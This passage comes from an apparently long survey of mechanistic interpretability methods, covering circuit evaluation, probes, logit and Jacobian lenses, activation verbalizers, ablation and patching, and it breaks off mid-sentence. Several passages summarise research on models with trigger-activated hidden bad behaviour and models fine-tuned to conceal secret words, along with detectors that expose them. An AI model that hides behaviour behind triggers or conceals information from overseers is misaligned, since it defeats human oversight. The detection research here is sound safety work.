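The Mary and John circuit did less well on completeness than on faithfulness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst case found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. In the minimality test, every head had some effect, though for some it was only about 1%.

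A simpler circuit without backup heads, negative name movers and some of the weaker heads had a faithfulness score of 0.1. By that measure it matched the model more closely than the full circuit did, but random removals showed that it was less complete. Papers also use the names of these scores for different measures. Makou and colleagues define minimality as the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit contains.

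Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and the model gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary" in 23% of prompts. Repeating "John" a third time instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

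### The circuit or a circuit?

None of these criteria guarantees that only one circuit will pass. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit as a network of its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

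They also tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. XOR allows many such assignments. For example, one neuron could detect "A or B" and another "not both", or the two could detect "A without B" and "B without A". The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

Starting from the algorithm didn't give a unique answer either. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing an internal value had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

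Many explanations may fit partly because XOR has only four input combinations. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. However, widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. The last layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

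Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. They trained a search to select edges that could do the task with all other edges set to zero, then repeated it with a penalty for reusing edges. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both produced the right name every time. Of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either subgraph, 96 appeared in both, an overlap of 4.1%.

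Removing the first subgraph from the model leaves 93% of the second's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, so the two are not just parallel copies like $C_1$ and $C_2$. The second subgraph works in isolation but not among the model's remaining edges. A search that trains its selection to perform the task may also assemble a route that the full model does not rely on. Even so, a subgraph's ability to perform the task is not enough to identify one circuit.

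Mahale measured how much the result depends on an analyst's settings. The study used GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running it. The 15,840 combinations of settings covered seven choices, such as how to ablate an edge and how to score a circuit, with every option taken from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about the model, of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits lead to statement $c$, the chance that two circuits give different statements is

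$$1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

This flip rate was 73.2%, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4% of their edges. The two most common statements attributed the behaviour to early layers (41.1% of circuits) and to late layers (28.5%).

Much of this instability comes from differences in size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit with 10 edges and one with 10,000 can overlap by at most 0.1%, and such pairs make up 18% of the total. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges. The discovered circuits were therefore more stable than random sets, but only up to 200 edges, because larger random sets touch nearly every component and so almost always lead to the same statement.

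The study covers one model and one task. In 52.3% of the combinations, no circuit met the selection rule, and just over half of the circuits that did meet it came from a single scoring method. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

The way researchers compare circuits also affects what they conclude. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They extracted three kinds of graph: a compact circuit, a wider one that includes the surrounding read and write components, and one chosen to stay within a limit on prediction error. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

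The ten most used attention heads in each model had an overlap of 0.666, but this fell to 0.028 when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random. Many heads had tied scores, and the program had originally picked whichever tied head came first in its list. If every head had the same score, this rule would pick heads 1 to 10 in both models and report a perfect overlap. The 0.666 is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.163, hardly above the 0.155 expected from a random baseline.

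Other results were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked their training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or treated queries and keys as separate nodes. They recommend that papers report the kind of graph, the selection threshold, the rule for handling ties and a random baseline.

### Different subgraphs, one computation

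One reply to these findings is that different subgraphs may carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D ... A B C" and should continue with D. They used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed condition, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The average overlap between circuits ranged from 37% to 79% across the models.

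Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared only in the circuits for one band and added them to a core shared by all conditions. These edges improved performance on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, whereas edges specific to rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words. The edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. They conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent subgraphs each time. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to switch between two rules, and the tests did separate the circuits in those models.

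This result concerns a change in word frequency, but other changes in the prompts can matter more. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different variants of the same task. Each circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Low overlap between two circuits is therefore compatible with one mechanism or two, so researchers have to run each circuit on the other's prompts to find out which.

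Mahale tested the reply more directly by recording which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Circuits that carry out the same computation should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, which is close to chance. Two circuits that are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

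Mahale's smallest circuits were right on only about half of the prompts, so they hardly perform the task and wouldn't be expected to agree. Makou and colleagues' circuits, by contrast, recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Low accuracy can't fully explain the low agreement, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. But when circuits rarely fail, kappa depends on a handful of errors. A low kappa means that the circuits fail on different prompts, so they can't be treated as interchangeable on any single prompt, though they could still reach their correct answers in the same way.

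## Observational methods

Researchers can record every number a network computes, so most studies of a unit begin by recording its values on many inputs. This takes little compute and does not change what the model computes. Inferring what the unit represents from those values is the difficult part.

### The inputs that activate a unit most

The simplest procedure is to run the model on a dataset and read the ten or so inputs that activate the unit most. If they share a property, the researcher names the unit after it.

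The name given to a unit can depend on the dataset, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They examined single coordinates of the 768-dimensional vector that represents a sentence in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. Among sentences from novels, they described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket.

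Other coordinates behaved similarly. Annotators, who did not know how the sentences had been chosen, found a shared pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists but in only 14% of random sets of ten. Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Top-ten lists for random directions showed patterns about as often as those for coordinates (82%). The coordinates are not MLP neurons, and their space has no obvious privileged basis, so random directions might show patterns less often than MLP neurons do. Still, a clear pattern in a top-ten list is weak evidence that the researcher has found a special unit.

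Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one corner of a dataset's region, so they resemble each other but differ from the sentences furthest along the same direction in another dataset. Some directions do keep a meaning across datasets. In 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs, depending on the dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the coordinate's activation. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets, though that is far more than chance would produce. Researchers should therefore check a proposed meaning on several datasets before stating it as more than a class claim.

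### Descriptions written by language models

Even small models have too many neurons for people to label by hand, so researchers now ask language models to write the descriptions. They also use language models to score them. In a method that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model reads only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. If $a_i$ is the true activation, $c_i$ the predicted one, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations, the score is the correlation

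$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}.$$

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 18 of the many other scores into one framework. Each score compares a unit's activations with a list of how well the description fits each input. The paper's example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

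| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Pictures that do both, as a share of those that do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In perhaps the most common evaluation, human raters see only the inputs that activate a unit strongly and judge whether the description fits them. This measures the first column, which doesn't penalize descriptions for being too broad, so "animal" scores as well as "pet". The second column doesn't penalize descriptions for being too narrow, so "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores. The correct description, "pet", scores higher than all the others only in the third column.

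Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The first randomly deletes half of the labels marking where a concept is present, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The second adds random labels until there are twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both checks. Only five of the 18 scores did so reliably, including the share in the third column and the correlation above.

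The correlation passed only when the test inputs were a fair sample. When half the inputs came from the strongest activations, as in Bills and colleagues' work, the score detected the added labels for just 60% of units. A small sample can miss the texts that a description wrongly covers. Suppose a neuron activates on 200 of 100,000 texts, and its description fits those 200 and 200 others. A random sample of 25 texts has only a 5% chance of including any of the others, so the description scores as well as a perfect one 95% of the time.

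Passing both checks is a minimum requirement, and the checks cover only which inputs activate the unit. A description of the neuron in the earlier example could perfectly cover its responses to chess and cooking but omit that it affects only the choice between chess pieces.

### Probes

A probe starts from a property and looks for it in the activations. Researchers label the inputs, for instance with the part of speech of each word, and train a classifier on the activations $h_i$ while the model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes probabilities for the possible labels and minimises the average surprise at the true labels $y_i$:

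$$p_i = \text{softmax}(W h_i + b), \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i(y_i).$$

An MLP probe adds one or more nonlinear layers. For both linear and MLP probes, high accuracy on new examples shows that the label can be predicted from the activations, but the probe may have learned part of the task itself. For example, if the activations reveal which word is present, a powerful probe can memorise each word's usual part of speech.

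Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary receives a random tag that it keeps in all sentences, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising them. They tested this measure on ELMo, a recurrent language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags.

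| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The MLP probe's extra 0.1 points of accuracy are almost no evidence about ELMo, since the probe can learn nearly arbitrary tags. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Probes are more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

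The choice of control is open to dispute. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random tag does not resemble language. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it has only one tag. Memorising each word's tag is therefore the best strategy for the control but not for the real task. A control is more convincing when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning recover the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperform it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin is 0.284 in AUROC,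 which is the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure.

Even a selective probe may find information that the model does not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of unfiltered data.

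Most of this information came from the word vectors with which training began. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% and was again almost equal for the two networks. In another test, the networks had to compare the first letters of letter strings, and the researchers inserted a "c" elsewhere at random. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance. These are small networks of older designs, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the rule that a model encodes only what its task requires.

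### Where a probe becomes a causal test

A linear probe also supplies a direction, and a researcher can delete it. If $w$ is the direction, the edited activation is

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and $\tilde h \cdot w = 0$, so the probe now reads the same value on every input. Other directions may still carry the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore trained a new probe on the edited activations, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then let BERT's output layer predict words from what remained. As a control, they deleted equally many random directions.

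| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes can easily read both properties, but deleting one of them does no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. One limit of the method is that removing the labels for grammatical relations meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting that many random dimensions did nearly as much damage. Deleting phrase starts did no harm in the last layer, but BERT may have used them in earlier layers. The result also changed when BERT had to predict a hidden word, and deleting phrase starts then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions.

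This study records the same activations as an ordinary probing study. Its causal evidence comes entirely from editing those activations and running the rest of the model with the edited values.

### Lenses on intermediate layers

A probe needs labels, whereas the logit lens uses the model's own final matrix as its reader. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, as a column, and $W_U$ is the final matrix, the lens computes

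$$z_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

Leaving normalisation aside, the model's true logits equal $z_\ell$, the logit lens's output at layer $\ell$, plus $W_U$ times everything that later layers add to the residual stream. The lens therefore gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. When the lens is applied at every layer, the predictions often start out vague and narrow towards the final answer.

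The final matrix can miss information that is present in another form. Suppose it reads only the first of two coordinates, an early layer writes the answer into the second, and a later layer moves it to the first. The lens will show nothing until the move. The tuned lens tries to correct this with a learned matrix and offset for each layer,

$$z_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = W_U (A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell),$$

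trained to bring its predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. This aim has a drawback. On the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, training rewards the lens for showing "Austin" even at a layer that has only reached "Texas". Barez and colleagues report evidence that the tuned lens does skip intermediate steps more than the logit lens.

The Jacobian lens, from 2026, replaces the learned correction with a matrix $J_\ell$, the derivative of the final residual stream at the current and later positions with respect to $h_\ell$, averaged over many prompts. It then reads $W_U J_\ell h_\ell$ after normalisation. According to *U-Space* (2026), the lens's developers found that estimating $J_\ell$ from ten prompts was already enough to outperform established lenses. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.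 It can show only single tokens, so a reader who sees "photo" cannot tell whether the model represents photographs or photoperiodism.

This lens is close to being an intervention, because a derivative measures what a tiny change would do. But the average derivative describes how such activations usually influence the output, so it does not establish what a particular activation did on a particular prompt.

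### Putting activations into words

Newer methods for reading activations produce sentences. Patchscopes (2024) inserts an activation into a second prompt, such as a list in which each word is repeated, and lets the model continue. This changes only the second run, which is used to read the activation, and not the run under study. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that training such models on more varied data consistently improved them.

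Natural language autoencoders, from 2026, need no question. A verbalizer turns the activation into a text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the squared error

$$\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(\text{verbalizer}(h)) \rVert^2.$$

A reader model that describes an activation fluently may be reconstructing the input text and answering from that, rather than describing the internal state of the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA reader for Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly, and the same model did equally well given only the text. Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. When the reader had knowledge that the model under study lacked, it often answered from that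 knowledge.

Text reconstruction may also explain some of what natural language autoencoders report, but not all of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that their training begins with summaries of the text before each activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on twelve fine-tuned models, each trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the hidden word at 14% to 27% of token positions, even though models with different secrets received the same text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of similar fine-tuned models and recovered most of the secret words from the difference.

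Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the fullest account of accuracy. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essayist. For almost all of 32 phrasings of each question, it guessed more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the document itself. However, the descriptions often contained false claims. Briefly rewarding true statements at the end of training reduced these, but doing so for longer made the descriptions vague.

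Every test score rose over the first 100 training steps. With further training, reconstruction improved, but the descriptions became less likely to name a plausible method for a maths problem. This can happen because the training objective is based on reconstruction, and a text that merely repeats the input can also help to reconstruct the activation.

In one test, the description had to reveal whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen3-8B's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. None of the improvements to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

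### Attention maps

An attention map shows the weights $a_{ij}$ that a head gives to each position. In 2019 two pairs of researchers disagreed about whether such maps explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction.

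Wiegreffe and Pinter replied, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that attention weights are part of a trained model, so changing them by hand for one input does not show that the model could have learned the alternative. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one wrong. They proposed tests to run before interpreting an attention map, such as checking whether a model with equal attention weights everywhere performs just as well, in which case the map can explain little.

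According to Ferrando and colleagues, the general view since then has been closer to Jain and Wallace's position that raw attention weights do not faithfully explain a model's behaviour. One reason is that each weight multiplies a vector, and the lengths of these vectors can differ. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two positions, whose vectors $x_j W_{OV}$ have lengths 1 and 10. The first position contributes a vector of length 0.8 and the second one of length 2, so the weights rank the two contributions in the wrong order. Several newer methods therefore measure the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \rVert$. Others combine such measures across layers to trace influence back to the input words, though critics consider a common way of doing so too simple.

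Circuit studies use attention maps more narrowly, to record where a single head reads. The record is accurate, but the head may pick up information other than the word at that position, as with the "a" that carried information about Zambia. The maps also don't show whether the head's output matters, which Wang and colleagues determined for the name mover heads by replacing their output.

### From readable to used

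A model does not necessarily use all the information a researcher can read from it. For example, let a hidden state consist of two numbers, $h = (p, q)$, where $p$ is 1 for past tense and −1 for present, and let all later components read only $q$. A probe for tense is always right, but changing $p$ has no effect on the output. If $q$ happens to equal $p$ on every recorded text, researchers cannot tell from probes on those recordings which of the two the model uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues point to the same gap in neuroscience: researchers can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

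A failed probe is not conclusive either. If $p$ and $q$ are independently 1 or −1 and the property is whether they are equal, a linear probe does no better than chance, though an MLP could easily use the property.

A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information, because the researcher built the probe and the network may contain no component that reads the same direction. Observation can establish more when it uses the network's own weights, for example to calculate a neuron's direct contribution to the logit difference. Likewise, if $a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$ is close to zero, the attention head moved almost nothing from position $j$. Indirect effects are harder to calculate because they pass through many nonlinear steps, so it is usually easier to change the unit and measure what happens.

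Some purposes do not require a claim that the model uses the information found in its activations. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for models with deliberately hidden bad behaviour, which appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The detector is based on the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Projecting new activations onto that direction separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. This is a class claim about the tested models and prompts, and recording activations is enough to support it. Further recordings would be needed to determine whether the detector works on a model that acquired such behaviour in another way.

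## Causal methods

Neural networks suit causal experiments unusually well because researchers know every weight and can repeat a run with only one activation changed. They still have to choose the activation's new value and interpret the resulting change in the output.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $m$ be a measure of the output, such as the logit difference, and let $z$ be a unit whose activation on input $x$ is $z_1$. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of replacing $z_1$ with another value $z_2$ as

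$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2)),$$

where "do" means that the researcher forces the value. If the logit difference is 3.5 in a normal run and 2.1 after the replacement, the indirect effect is 1.4. It is "indirect" because the input influences the output through the unit.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses "indirect effect" in a different sense. It calls the whole change the total effect (with the opposite sign). The direct effect is the change that remains when every other unit keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change when the unit stays at $z_1$ and the other units take the values they would have after the replacement. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference, and a later MLP adds another 0.4 in response to the head's output. Removing the head lowers the logit difference by 1.4, of which 1 is the direct effect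 and 0.4 the indirect effect. Under the other definition, the head's indirect effect is the full 1.4.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Zero ablation sets the unit to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampled ablation sets it to its value on another input. Each can put the network into a state that no text would produce.

Zero usually has no special meaning for an activation. If a head always writes a large constant vector, later layers may depend on it, and zero ablation removes this constant along with the information. Zero ablation can also shrink the residual stream, which makes the final normalisation scale up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for a head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. Normalisation amplified the remaining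 signal on all of these tokens after zero ablation, on 98.75% after mean ablation and on 90.66% after resampled ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

Kadem and Zheng note that mean ablation reduces the risk of unusual activations. Some risk remains because an average can lie where no real activation does. If a model places the seven days of the week on a circle, their average is the centre, which does not represent any day.

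Resampled ablation uses only values that the unit actually takes, but combining them with the model's other activations can produce a state that no input would. Inserting a head's output from a text about Alice into the Mary and John prompt gives later layers a mixture they would never otherwise receive, and adds a new name as well as removing an old one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) still prefers values from other inputs, arguing that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations that can occur. The result also depends on which input supplies the replacement, so McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 prompts.

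Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They take two prompts with opposite answers, on which a neuron has activations $a$ and $a'$. A replacement value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - (a + a')}{a - a'}.$$

The dose is 1 for the original activation, −1 for the activation from the other prompt, and 0 for their midpoint, which carries no information about the answer. Suppose a neuron's activation is $a = 6$ on a true statement and $a' = 2$ on a false one, so the midpoint is 4. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 3, mean ablation gives a dose of −0.5 and zero ablation gives −2. Mean ablation partly reverses the signal and zero ablation inserts twice the signal of the opposite answer, so neither method removes the signal.

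A circuit's score therefore depends on the ablation. Makou and colleagues warn that the choice of ablation may even change which circuit a search recovers for the same model and task. One response is to make the choice part of the claim. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) always evaluates a circuit together with a setting that specifies what to replace and with which values, which may also be constants learned for the purpose. This makes the score interpretable but not robust. If a circuit performs well under one kind of ablation and badly under another, we know only that it can do the task with one kind of background.

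### Restoring and corrupting

Activation patching requires two prompts that differ in something specific, one called clean and the other corrupted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A corrupting patch inserts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether this breaks the answer. A restoring patch inserts an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether this brings the answer back.

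These tests can disagree completely. Suppose a network has two parts, A and B, each of which outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In one version, the network computes OR, and the logit difference is 4 if at least one part outputs 1. In another, it computes AND, and the difference is 4 only if both parts output 1. In both versions, the difference is otherwise 0.

| Network | Clean run | Clean run, A corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, A restored |
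|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A AND B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether part A appears to matter depends on the direction of the patch, even though A behaves the same way in all these runs. In the OR network, corrupting A changes nothing, but restoring A alone recovers the whole answer. In the AND network, corrupting A destroys the answer and restoring it has no effect.

In real models, an induction head and the previous-token head that feeds it resemble an AND gate, while name movers and their backups resemble an OR gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes combining patches in both directions when building a circuit.

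A restoring patch can also succeed at one point in a circuit without revealing any of the earlier components involved. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because the neuron computed that output in a run where everything before it was clean, but restoring the head alone has no effect.

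The choice of prompts also limits what a patch can find. Patching between a sentence about the leader of Germany and one about the leader of America will miss any part of the model that registers only that the answer is a country, because that part does the same thing in both runs. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" in a prompt about the Colosseum would find the parts that select which fact about it to retrieve.

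The measure can mislead as well. Suppose the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, where "John" has a logit of 5 and "Mary" a logit of 1. A patch that merely damages the model might lower "John" to 1 and leave "Mary" unchanged. The difference would rise to 0, halfway to the clean value, though the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures, but they advise checking the individual logits too. They are wary of probabilities because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

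### Changing two parts at once

Researchers often measure each head's effect separately and then combine the results into one account. This assumes that a head's effect stays the same when other heads change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why patching one part at a time may not test this assumption.

Let part A output $a$ and let a later part B normally compute $b = a$. On the clean prompt both equal 1. Compare two hypotheses about the output:

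$$y = b \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = b + 3(a-1)(b-a).$$

If a researcher sets A to 0, B becomes 0 too, and both hypotheses predict $y = 0$. If the researcher sets only B to 0, A stays at 1, and both again predict 0. Their predictions differ only when the researcher changes A while holding B at 1, in which case the first predicts 1 and the second predicts −2.

For the hypotheses that Kadu and colleagues considered in trained models, single patches always showed some sign of the interactions between parts, but the signal was often weak. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction they predicted from the connection between two parts produced a mean-square signal more than ten times as large when they patched both parts together as when they patched one.

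Kadu and colleagues then tested one connection in the circuit for the Mary and John task. When they held a name mover's output fixed and changed an earlier S-inhibition head, the name mover's effect changed by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. A preplanned replication on 24 new prompts also met their criteria for a small change. The usual practice of adding up separate effects therefore seems safe for this connection, although they call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

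### Path patching

Path patching changes only what one chosen part receives from another, whereas ordinary patching changes what every later part receives. The residual stream makes this easy because a later part's input is a sum that includes each earlier part's output. To patch the path from A to C, the researcher takes the copy of the residual stream that C reads, subtracts A's original output and adds A's output from the other prompt. All other parts still read the original stream.

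Path patching can distinguish between two arrangements that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens the signal. Suppose that corrupting A lowers the logit difference by 2 in both cases. If the researcher corrupts only the direct path from A to the output, the logit difference stays the same in the first arrangement but falls by A's own contribution, perhaps 1, in the second. Wang and colleagues used this method to trace the Mary and John circuit.

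### Gradient estimates and automated search

Exact patching needs a separate run for every unit, which is slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a derivative:

$$m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2)) - m(x) \approx (z_2 - z_1) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\bigg|_{z = z_1}.$$

The researcher runs the model once on each prompt to record the activations, and a single backward pass supplies the derivatives for every unit.

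The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the unit's value. Suppose $m = \min(z, 1)$ and the patch changes $z$ from 3 to 0. The true effect is −1, but the derivative at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients instead average the derivative between 3 and 0, which gives 1/3. Multiplying that by the change in $z$, −3, gives the true effect of −1. Researchers can use the fast estimate to choose candidates and then measure their effects exactly by patching.

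Automated circuit search applies patching to the whole graph. The procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* starts at the output and tests each incoming edge by overwriting it with a corrupted value. It keeps the edges that affect the output, then moves back to the parts they come from. *MechRL* (2026) replaces this fixed procedure with a learned policy that removes edges from GPT-2 small and receives a reward for keeping the circuit faithful. After training on twelve behaviours, the same policy found faithful circuits for all of them and for one behaviour it had not seen.

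The OR problem also affects searches that remove one edge at a time. If either edge A or edge B is enough to produce the behavior, a search that tests A first can remove it, because B still works, but then has to keep B. The resulting circuit includes only the edge that was tested second, even though both are part of the mechanism.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests whether a proposed algorithm describes what a network computes in the places that patching shows to matter. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. The algorithm is the high-level model, with a few variables that people can understand. It is faithful to the network if interventions on its variables have the same results as matching interventions on the network.

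Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes $S = x + y$ and then $S + z$. The researcher suspects that a certain activation holds $S$. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a base of (1, 2, 3) and a source of (4, 5, 7). In the algorithm, replacing the base's $S$ with the source's gives $9 + 3 = 12$. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by patching the activation. An output of 12 supports the proposal. If the activation held only $x$, the output would be $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$, and if it held $y + z$, the output would be $1 + 12 = 13$.

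Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. For $N$ pairs of inputs, it is

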